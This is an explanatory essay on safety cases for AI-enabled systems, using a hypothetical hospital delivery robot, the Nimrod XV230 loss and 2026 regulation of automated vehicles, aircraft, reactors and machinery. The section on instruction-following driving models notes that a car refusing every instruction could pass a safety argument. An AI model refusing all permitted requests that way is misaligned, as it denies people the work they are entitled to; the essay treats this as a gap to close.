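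| Unproved premise | Side claim | Assumption (oval marked "A") |
| Unfinished part | Note on the claim | Diamond under the goal |

The usual way to build a GSN diagram is a six-step method by Tim Kelly of the University of York. The writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, states what the strategy relies on, and writes the sub-claims. The writer repeats these steps for each sub-claim until evidence can support it directly, then cites that evidence as the sixth step. Hawkins applies the method to the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Before arguing for this claim, the writer has to specify which pump, what use counts as routine, and how safe is adequate.

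Hawkins also recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument contains only what bears directly on how a hazard arises or is controlled. Reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the testers' competence, go into a confidence argument, and the duties of the people who run the system go into an operational argument. Markers on the diagram link the three. When writers mix them, readers struggle to find the part that explains why the system is safe.

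### One branch for the hospital robot

The branch below deals with the hazard that has caused the hospital most trouble so far. All its figures are assumed.

| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Contact with an undetected person is sufficiently rare |
| C1 | Context | "Sufficiently rare" means at most 0.1 contacts a year across the fleet |
| C2 | Context | Fifty robots with the frozen network that the maker tested, inside their operational design domain |
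| A1 | Assumption | The fleet runs for 200,000 hours a year |
| A2 | Assumption | Nobody approaches a robot faster than 1.6 m/s |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue that dangerous motions are rare, that the safeguards stop nearly all of them, and that few causes defeat both layers |
| G2 | Goal | The planner makes at most one dangerous motion per 1,000 hours |
| E1 | Solution | Ward trial with ten dangerous motions in 17,000 hours, counted from ceiling recordings |
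| G3 | Goal | The laser scanner and floor sensor together miss at most one in 2,000 dangerous motions, leaving aside causes they share with the planner |
| E2 | Solution | 6,000 staged runs at a mannequin without a collision |
| G4 | Goal | A shared cause defeats both the planner and the safeguards in at most one in 10,000 dangerous motions |
| E3 | Solution | Engineers' review of shared causes |

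The limit in C1 is based on the pessimistic assumption that every contact causes a serious injury. This assumption leaves some room for the robots' other hazards within the hospital's limit of 0.1 serious injuries a year among patients, visitors and other staff.

A reviewer can now challenge each part of the branch. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step or a piece of evidence. The reviewer first objects to A2, because a visitor's child can run at 3 m/s. The maker accepts this, recalculates the separation distances for 3 m/s and lowers the robots' speed limits to match. The change resolves the defeater but slows deliveries.

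The second defeater is harder to resolve. The network, the scanner and the floor sensor may all miss a fallen patient's arm under a thick blanket. The floor sensor is assumed to use ultrasound, which thick cloth absorbs, and its maker has tested it only on bare plastic mannequins. If all three failed together twice a year, the failure rate would be twenty times the limit.

Until this is settled, G4 keeps its diamond and G1 is not established. The maker could test the floor sensor on arms under the hospital's own blankets. It could instead fit a soft skirt that stops the robot at the lightest touch, but that would change the claim from avoiding contact to making contact harmless. The managers could also narrow C2 to the basement routes for now.

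### Steps that leave doubts nowhere to hide

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to write such arguments. Steps should be deductive wherever possible, rather than inductive as usual, so that the claim must be true if the sub-claims are.

The hospital's branch fails this test. At 200 dangerous motions a year, G3 allows 0.1 contacts and G4 allows another 0.02. All the sub-claims could be true and the robots could still make 0.12 contacts a year, which is over the limit. A reviewer reading the argument inductively would probably have accepted it, since the numbers look about right. To repair the step, the maker has to tighten G3 to one in 2,500, which raises the number of clean staged runs needed from 6,000 to 7,500.

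A deductive step also needs a side claim that the sub-claims cover every possibility. The sub-claims about the planner and scanner don't, because a porter who has released the brakes to clear a doorway could push the robot into somebody. Such side claims are often impossible to prove, so doubt remains, but stating them lets the reader see the doubt and ask for evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the writer mark the gap where a deductive step seems impossible.

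They sort defeaters into two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or doesn't bear on the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. To find the first kind, they recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure that does this is

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is G4, and the alternative is a blind spot affecting 1 per cent of dangerous motions. The staged runs used an upright mannequin in clear air, so a clean record is just as likely with the blind spot as without it, and its weight is zero. If the maker instead recreated the fleet's 200 real dangerous motions and the safeguards stopped them all, the probability of that result would be about 90 per cent under the claim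 and 12 per cent under the alternative. The weight would be about 0.76.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that judging each probability as high, medium or low is usually enough to expose weak evidence, so they don't generally want assessors to calculate the numbers.

Assessors judge confidence in the case separately from the logic of its steps, because a valid argument can still rest on doubtful premises. If an assessor thinks each of three sub-claims is 95 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent. Some researchers calculate a single confidence figure for the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice, since their proponents usually offer one plausible example instead of an experiment.

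Assurance 2.0 allows some doubts to remain if the assessors have searched thoroughly for defeaters, dealt with those that could change the conclusion, and made a conscious decision about the rest. As part of that search, somebody can write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

### What a whole case has to cover

Even a flawless branch of the argument is little use if the safety case leaves out a hazard or a group of people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers an overall structure for the case. The argument should be balanced (weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (connecting its technical and social sides) and grounded (resting on established safety practice).

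The structure has four parts, and the hospital would need at least three of them. An ethics argument would cover the transfer of risk from porters to patients, and the ceiling cameras, which catch missed motions but also film people in nightgowns. A system argument would cover hazards, scanners and staff. A third argument would cover the vision network and use the AMLAS method for its data and tests. The fourth covers general-purpose models, and the hospital would need it only if the robots took spoken orders through one. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) discusses the particular difficulties this part poses for developers who build on another company's closed model.

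UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, is a long checklist of things a safety case must address, including interaction with pedestrians, machine learning, maintenance, software tools, data links and the end of the vehicle's life. Its prompts range from mandatory to recommended, and a writer can set some aside by explaining why they don't apply. According to the blog Safe Autonomy, anything related to safety belongs in the case under the standard. A checklist helps writers catch omissions, which are the hardest flaws to see in their own work, but it doesn't ensure that they answer the prompts well.

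Aurora, an American company that automates lorries, published its own framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- the vehicle is safe in normal operation ("proficient")
- it is safe when something breaks ("fail-safe")
- the company finds and corrects safety problems ("continuously improving")
- the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events ("resilient")
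- the company itself is trustworthy

Each of these divides into more specific claims, and Aurora adapts the set depending on whether a person is on board to supervise. In spring 2025 it declared its safety case complete for one route between Dallas and Houston and began running trucks there without anyone at the wheel. Weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though it said the observer wasn't needed for safety.

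Aurora's framework is stronger for including the company, because a badly run company can ruin a good design. But the split between "proficient" and "fail-safe" could leave neither of two teams handling a hazard such as a cracked lens in steam, as could happen under the car standards. The public framework also leaves out the evidence for its claims, so outsiders can judge its coverage but not whether the lorries are safe. Aurora told investors what percentage of the work on its claims it had finished. That percentage is a poor measure of risk, because the hospital's branch would look nearly complete with only the work on the blanket unfinished.

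### A car that takes instructions

None of these structures covers in much detail a vehicle that follows its passengers' instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable GSN argument patterns for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving that also produces a commentary. One pattern is for arguing that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

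Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but could kill a pedestrian behind the car. Yu and colleagues therefore divide each claim by what the vehicle is doing, such as changing lanes, overtaking or waiting at an intersection. The usual hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong. They extend it to list safe instructions and their expected results, because otherwise a car that refused every instruction could satisfy the first pattern.

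The resulting case covers much less than driving on real roads. Its stated context is a simulator in which pedestrians behave randomly and the car has only a camera. One reason given for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator's scoring. The case leaves ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for future work, though passengers will surely give some. The procedure for building the case includes finding suitable evidence for each bottom-level goal, but has no explicit step for finding evidence against it.

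The patterns are another reason for the hospital to let staff send the robot only to destinations on a fixed list. A nurse who tells the robot to "go round him" may not have noticed the drip line on the patient's far side.

### The aircraft that was safe anyway

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

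Fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints, where it met a duct carrying very hot air. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, there is at least an even chance that no part failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together, these changes put fuel next to a source of ignition.

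BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The writers had listed the fire hazard from the duct as number H73. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The summary also reports that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems staff gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without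 reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The case was also wrong about the aircraft, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
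| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected much of this. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that none of them took part in the safety case and that very few knew it existed (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers).

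Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because fuel leaks had been common for decades, crews were flying the aircraft harder in its last years, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss. Nobody can prove that, but the hazard was already listed and someone only had to take it seriously.

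### Signs of a bad case

The first fault to look for is an argument that assumes its conclusion. If the hospital's consultant writes that the robots have an excellent record elsewhere and that the report "documents" their safety, the managers should ask what finding would have changed the consultant's conclusion. Kelly describes a related fault, the "apologetic" safety case, written after the design is final to explain why its defects are acceptable.

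Excessive length is another warning sign. Haddon-Cave found that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor", and that minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. He has also seen GSN charts that were yards long, and Kelly warns that complex coloured graphics make both writers and readers overconfident.

A manager can check whether the hospital has left the thinking behind its safety case to a consultant by asking staff to explain the blanket problem. If nobody can explain it without calling the consultant, the hospital doesn't understand its own case. The porters should also read the description of the corridors, since they will know whether the fire doors stay shut.

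The managers should check actions marked closed against the evidence used to close them. An entry such as "Closed: referred to maker" shows only that someone contacted the manufacturer, not that the hazard was fixed. The managers should pick several closed entries, including those for the worst hazards, and inspect the robot itself.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but bring them in-house, shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe. The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The recommendation that operators and maintainers play a major part in the writing probably mattered more than the name.

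### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, thinks the problem is more basic than bad practice. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. In a 2020 talk, reported in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she argued that using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is futile, and that engineers should use it early to find requirements that make the design safer.

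The alternative is to require developers to follow a set process. Leveson (2014) argues in *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that this avoids confirmation bias because developers don't choose what to show the regulator. This is partly right, since a rule that the maker must report every test of the floor sensor would stop it from reporting only the good ones. But somebody still has to decide what to test, and an analyst who believes the robots are safe may never think of a blanket. Wilkinson adds in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rules also contain an unproved claim that whoever follows them will be safe.

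In his investigation of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave counted the outsourced safety case as one of seven steps to the loss, along with poor design, ageing aircraft and budget cuts. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Critics sometimes overstate his finding. For example, slides in the archive of CPS-VO, an American research network, state that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases.

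The main reply to Leveson is that somebody other than the writer should try to break the argument. Wilkinson says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes so strongly emphasize challenge by the regulator. Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for defeaters to be as systematic as the search for hazards, with the results recorded in the case. Hawkins has writers stop after each level of the argument to look for challenges before adding the next, so that finding a fault can still lead to a change in the design.

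Leveson is right that writing an argument for safety doesn't make anybody look for danger. Having the argument independently reviewed answers that objection only if the reviewer actually examines it. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who didn't read the reports. A developer who adopts safety cases therefore has to pay separately for people to look for danger.

### What the evidence shows

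The evidence for safety cases had hardly improved four years after Sujan and colleagues looked for it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the method's value "poor", and they have no motive to understate it because they develop the method themselves. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own work. Reports of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes.

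The most useful British review, by the consultancy Vectra in 2003, found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Wilkinson quotes these findings against Leveson, and also disputes Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Leveson gave no source for that claim, but Wilkinson's North Sea figures begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime did. Neither writer is neutral, and Wilkinson helped to develop the regime.

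A decisive study would be very hard to run. Major accidents are rare, no company will build the same plant twice for comparison, and safety cases usually arrive with other reforms. The cost of a safety case also matters, because a company could spend that money on something else, such as more sensors.

It is easier to test whether GSN helps reviewers find faults in a safety case than whether it makes patients safer. Researchers could plant known faults, such as a missing blanket test, then give some reviewers the GSN diagram and others the same argument in prose, and count how many faults each group finds.

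### Who may refuse

An independent assessor must be able to criticise an argument, a skill Kelly considers rarer than the ability to write one. The hospital's assessor should understand neural networks and laser scanners, and should not have helped design the robots. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment but lets the assessor work for the developer, provided the assessor is independent of the people who built the system. The hospital would do better to hire its own assessor, since a maker can easily stop employing one who keeps finding faults.

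The best time to start independent review is before the maker fixes the design. Hawkins's method allows review at several points during development. The Military Aviation Authority accepted a recommendation to endorse safety cases at key milestones and again before it registers an aircraft. The hospital might have the hazard list reviewed first, then the test plan before testing starts, and then the finished case.

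An assessor who can only comment is easy to overrule, so the hospital could give its assessor the power to stop the robots from entering the wards, and let the chief executive overturn that decision only in writing, with reasons. Regulators in some industries have the legal power to refuse, but most hospitals would have to create the assessor's power by contract. The assessor should also have to record which documents they read and which parts of the robot they inspected.

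Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders use a "validator" to check whether a submitted case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic. Software is well suited to checking completeness and consistency, and could have caught the hospital's total of 0.12 contacts, but a person has to lift a blanket to find out what the floor sensor detects.

### When a language model writes the case

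Developers have begun to use language models both to write safety arguments and to challenge them. In 2025, Odu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 models could fill in a GSN pattern with a particular system's details, but sometimes made mistakes about how the pattern's elements relate. The models fell short of human experts, and the researchers recommended that people and models share the work. Gohar and colleagues had earlier used language models to look for defeaters in the safety cases of two systems, and the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Newer models are much stronger, so these results probably understate what models can do now.

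Better drafting would not remove the main danger, which is that managers who haven't worked through the argument may understand it no better than the Nimrod team understood theirs. A model that can write 500 fluent pages in an afternoon also makes it easier to produce an overlong safety case. Haddon-Cave's criticism of outsourcing the thinking to consultants applies equally to outsourcing it to software.

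Finding defeaters seems a better use of the model, because a person can check each suggestion and a bad one only wastes time. The defeaters it can find depend on the documents it has. If it had read only the Nimrod safety case, it couldn't have known that the hot duct was in use throughout the flight. With the maintenance records as well, it could have compared the claimed leak rate of one in a million hours with the 30 leaks a year.

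The hospital can measure how well the model finds faults before relying on it. Suppose the assessor plants 20 faults in a copy of the safety case, and the model finds 16 of them but also raises 300 mistaken objections. Dismissing those at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which may be worthwhile for a fleet of robots but would tempt a busy assessor to stop reading. The hospital should also avoid using the same model to write and review the case, because if the model missed the blanket when writing the argument, it may well miss it again when reviewing.

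## Getting approval on roads, in the air, in nuclear plants and in factories

The hospital's assessor can keep the robots off the wards only because the managers agreed to this in a contract. The law gives public authorities a similar power over cars, aircraft and reactors. Not all of these authorities ask for a safety case, and most factory robots can go on sale without approval from anyone outside the company.

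### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments at a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task under the conditions they are designed for. They voted on the same technical rules twice, because two treaties govern vehicle standards and some countries belong to only one. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that wins approval in one country can sell the car in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada but has no such mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes No. 185 as binding on countries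 that apply it, and No. 26 as a template that countries may write into their own law.

Under No. 185, a manufacturer has to convince a national approval authority. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists what the draft rules required:

- a safety management system that covers development, production and use, and that auditors can inspect
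- evidence that the simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk
- monitoring in service, with reports to the authority on serious occurrences
- equipment in the vehicle that records safety data

Under the rules, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that they set no quantitative performance limits. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests before they accept a safety claim. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

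This approach suits learned components, but it demands a lot of the officials who read the safety case. Under mutual recognition, their mistakes also affect other countries. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to countries that accept an approval granted elsewhere. The British representative replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer with a weak safety case therefore has a reason to look for the least demanding authority.

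Officials are still working out how to apply the rules consistently. In September 2026, Britain listed mismatches in No. 185, including requirements with no instructions for assessing them and assessments that match no requirement. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Meanwhile, two authorities could check the same safety case in different ways. Workshops on applying the rules began in October, and the experts submitted a guidance document in November to reduce such differences.

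Cars are harder to regulate when a single model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan proposed in October that the experts consider specific requirements for such cars (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One of its concerns was that investigators may struggle to find out why the model caused an accident. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through a company's processes, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. That would save work, but the public would depend on the manufacturer to notice if retraining made a model worse at detecting, say, wheelchair users.

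### When the UN rules take effect

Reports differed on the timing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly one month, but that fits neither set of rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the forum established No. 26 on the day of the vote, when twelve parties supported it and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. But each country still has to decide what to do with it.

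No. 185 is not in force in early December 2026 because members of the 1958 treaty can still object to it. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 gave them six months to do so, until the end of January 2027. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of them object. The Straits Times counts 62 members, so thirteen would have to object to block it. The regulation will probably survive, since the members who voted in June did so unanimously.

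The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for fully automated vehicles. In its original form, it covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The manufacturer submits a description of the operational design domain, a safety concept, test results and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. A robotaxi on easy streets is therefore compared with manual driving in similar conditions, not with a national average that includes icy rural roads. Member states can still decide where approved vehicles may operate, so EU approval doesn't guarantee that a manufacturer can run its vehicles in any city.

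China's representative described a national rule that is based on the draft of the UN's No. 26 but has more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a mandatory Chinese standard, published on 30 July 2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Britain adds a driving test

British law divides the decision into stages, which the Department for Transport describes in *Automated vehicles* (2026). In type approval, officials check the vehicle and its manufacturer against technical rules, which would include No. 185. In authorisation, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. A regulator then monitors safety data and can enforce compliance. The law also allows independent investigation of incidents. A company that wants to carry passengers can also apply for a permit,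 which may need the consent of local authorities.

Only parts of the UK's system for self-driving vehicles are in operation. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit rules came into force on 15 May 2026 and that applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, with the first passenger services expected before the end of the year. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says the full system, including authorisation, is expected in the second half of 2027. The principles that will guide authorisation are still in draft, and the minister responsible said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) that the government would put them to Parliament in 2027.

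The draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, because people find it easier to recognise a careful driver than to define one statistically. British driving-test officials have adapted their examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch authority is considering whether to compare them with drivers good enough to start training as examiners. The British government considered setting a higher standard than the UN rules' careful and competent driver, but decided against it because nobody had defined such a standard and extra requirements could delay the vehicles.

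The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers. That inference is weak for a learned component. An examiner who sees a learner driver stop for one pedestrian can reasonably assume that the learner would also stop for a woman pushing her wheelchair backwards with her feet, but nobody can assume this of a neural network. A driving test can reveal a vehicle's bad habits, such as passing a school too fast, but it can't replace tests of how the vehicle responds to each group of people. The manufacturer's safety case would have to provide those tests.

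### In America, it depends on the steering wheel

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls can go on sale without any federal official reading a safety case. States can add conditions, and California requires permits. If a vehicle doesn't meet an existing safety standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel or pedals, the manufacturer needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before selling it.

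NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains how a manufacturer can get an exemption from federal safety standards for commercial use. The manufacturer can argue, for example, that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards. NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments and decides whether an exemption would serve the public interest. It can refuse or attach conditions. The law caps most such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

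Since June 2025, NHTSA has been willing to change the conditions of an authorisation as the technology develops. It might first allow a small, slow service in one district and later extend it. This resembles good safety case practice, because the permitted service can expand as evidence accumulates. However, missing hardware triggers the review, so two robotaxis with identical software could receive very different scrutiny if only one has an unused steering wheel.

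NHTSA's other proposals may reduce that scrutiny. In March 2026, it proposed that automated vehicles without manual controls should no longer need a gear display, windscreen wipers or a defroster. These changes are sensible, since the wiper rules exist to help a driver see. But as NHTSA removes such requirements, fewer manufacturers will need an exemption, and the agency will have fewer chances to examine the software before sale.

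A federal standard for the driving itself could fill the gap. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, but American law requires such standards to be objective, with tests a manufacturer can use to show that its vehicle complies. A safety case doesn't fit that requirement easily, because somebody has to judge whether the argument is good enough. The United States voted for No. 26, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says signatories are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, or to give written reasons if they can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, but it is taking comments until July 2027.

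For now, NHTSA relies mainly on finding problems after vehicles are sold, so a dangerous vehicle can stay on the road until somebody notices the danger. The agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up on these and similar reports on driver-assistance systems had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

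### How critical a learned component may be in an aircraft

An aircraft maker must convince the aviation authority that a new type meets the rules before the authority will certify it for service. They first agree how the maker will show that each system complies. This is difficult for a supplier whose system uses a neural network, because the usual method for software is to trace requirements to lines of code.

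The European regulator, EASA, has published the clearest limits. Aircraft software has five levels, set by the worst effect that an error could have.

| Software level | Worst effect of an error | Learned components under EASA's 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Excluded at first |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Excluded at first |
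| C | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | Possible |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | Possible |
| E | No effect on safety | Possible |

The guidance isn't law, but it tells applicants what EASA is likely to expect while the agency writes detailed rules. America's FAA published a roadmap in 2024 that takes a similar step-by-step approach, starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service. But it sets no ceiling like EASA's and doesn't give suppliers an accepted method.

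That method is supposed to come from a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition concentrates on models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The standard is still a draft. Once it is published, the regulators will also have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules, as they did with DO-178C for conventional software.

Suppliers can do more with a learned component if they design the rest of the system well. If a catastrophe could happen only when two independent parts both failed, ARP4754B, aviation's guidelines for system development, can allow one part at Level A and the other at Level C. A supplier could build a conventional monitor to Level A and put the neural network at Level C, where EASA may accept it. The monitor is a form of the hospital robot's guard that a regulator recognises. The lower level wouldn't be justified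 if fog could blind both the network's camera and the monitor's sensor, because the two parts would not be independent.

Some of the most impressive automation in civil aircraft has avoided the problem of certifying learned components by not using them. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, uses conventional software to choose an airport and land a light aircraft if the pilot collapses. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X comes closer to machine learning, because a computer worked out its table of advice by optimising over a model of aircraft encounters. But engineers can inspect the finished table entry by entry. Neither EASA nor the FAA has announced approval of a neural network at Level A or B.

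### Near a reactor, but not in charge of it

The operator of a nuclear plant has to convince the regulator. British operators must sort proposed modifications by how much they matter to safety, and their regulator, ONR, can require them to get its agreement before starting work on the most important ones. American operators can make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they need a licence amendment, which the NRC can refuse, for any change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in equipment important to safety.

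British and American nuclear rules both make it hard to use a neural network in a protection system, because nobody can yet calculate how often the network will fail. An operator who wanted to replace Sizewell B's secondary protection system with a network would have no accepted way to support the same reliability claim, and an American operator couldn't easily show that the increase in risk was minimal.

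In a 2024 joint paper, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators ask operators to apply established nuclear principles, such as defence in depth, and to match their effort to the consequences of failure. An operator therefore has to prove more about an AI system the closer its role is to protecting the reactor. The paper doesn't ban AI from safety functions or create new legal requirements.

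| Use of AI | What stands between an error and the reactor | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Searching plant documents | A person who reads the source | In use |
| Predicting which pump needs maintenance | Engineers, and the protection system | Feasible, if the operator checks the effect on safety equipment |
| Adjusting the plant within fixed limits | Conventional controls and the protection system | Needs a strong case for the limits |
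| Deciding whether to shut down the reactor | Possibly nothing | No accepted way to show that it is reliable enough |

In November 2024, the operator of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, announced a generative AI tool for searching the plant's technical documents. Even a search tool carries some risk, because a technician could follow an outdated procedure that it found. The plant's ordinary document controls should catch that, as long as people keep using them.

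Regulators have also looked for problems before receiving applications. In a trial that ended in 2023, ONR and Britain's Environment Agency brought experts together to work through possible uses of AI, including robots for handling radioactive material in sealed boxes. A 2024 study for the NRC looked for gaps in the agency's existing guidance. Some of the guidance was written for tasks performed by people, so it didn't help with judging a machine that did those tasks instead. These exercises help regulators ask better questions, but they don't provide the missing failure rate.

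### Machines that their makers approve

Most machinery in Europe needs no outside approval. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the machine complies with the law and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can later demand the file and order an unsafe machine off the market. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, keeps this system but makes an exception for some machine learning.

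The exception covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess these systems and can refuse to certify them. It is debatable whether the exception covers a network that its maker has frozen. The maker can argue that nothing evolves after the sale, while a cautious assessor can reply that the behaviour evolved during training and nobody wrote it down. The assessor's reading reflects the danger better, since a frozen network can misread a pale blanket just as badly as one still learning.

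The regulation also has new requirements for machines that move by themselves. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. Like the hospital's remote staff, the supervisor would be too slow to prevent most collisions.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including managing risk, checking the data and arranging human oversight. AI counts as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products and the product needs an outside assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month, and those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Machine makers had asked legislators to regulate AI in machinery only through the Machinery Regulation, so a maker needs to check which duties of the amended Act still apply to it directly.

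Manufacturers usually show that they meet such laws by following technical standards. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The new edition incorporates the separation rules from ISO/TS 15066, states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and adds cybersecurity. It also stresses that safety depends on the whole application, so a slow, low-force robot arm can still be dangerous if it holds a knife.

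But ISO 10218 is for industrial robots, and an employer can train the people around those. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, is a closer fit for the hospital's machine. It requires a function that detects people to have fewer than about one dangerous failure per million hours, the same rate as the hospital's target for injuries. But the standard's figure counts scanner breakdowns, not injuries, so it leaves out the times when a working scanner misses a patient's arm because its beam passes above it. The standard also excludes areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, as many people in a hospital corridor are. A separate standard for personal care and service robots, ISO 13482, covers contact with the public, but it dates from 2014 and has little on learned components.

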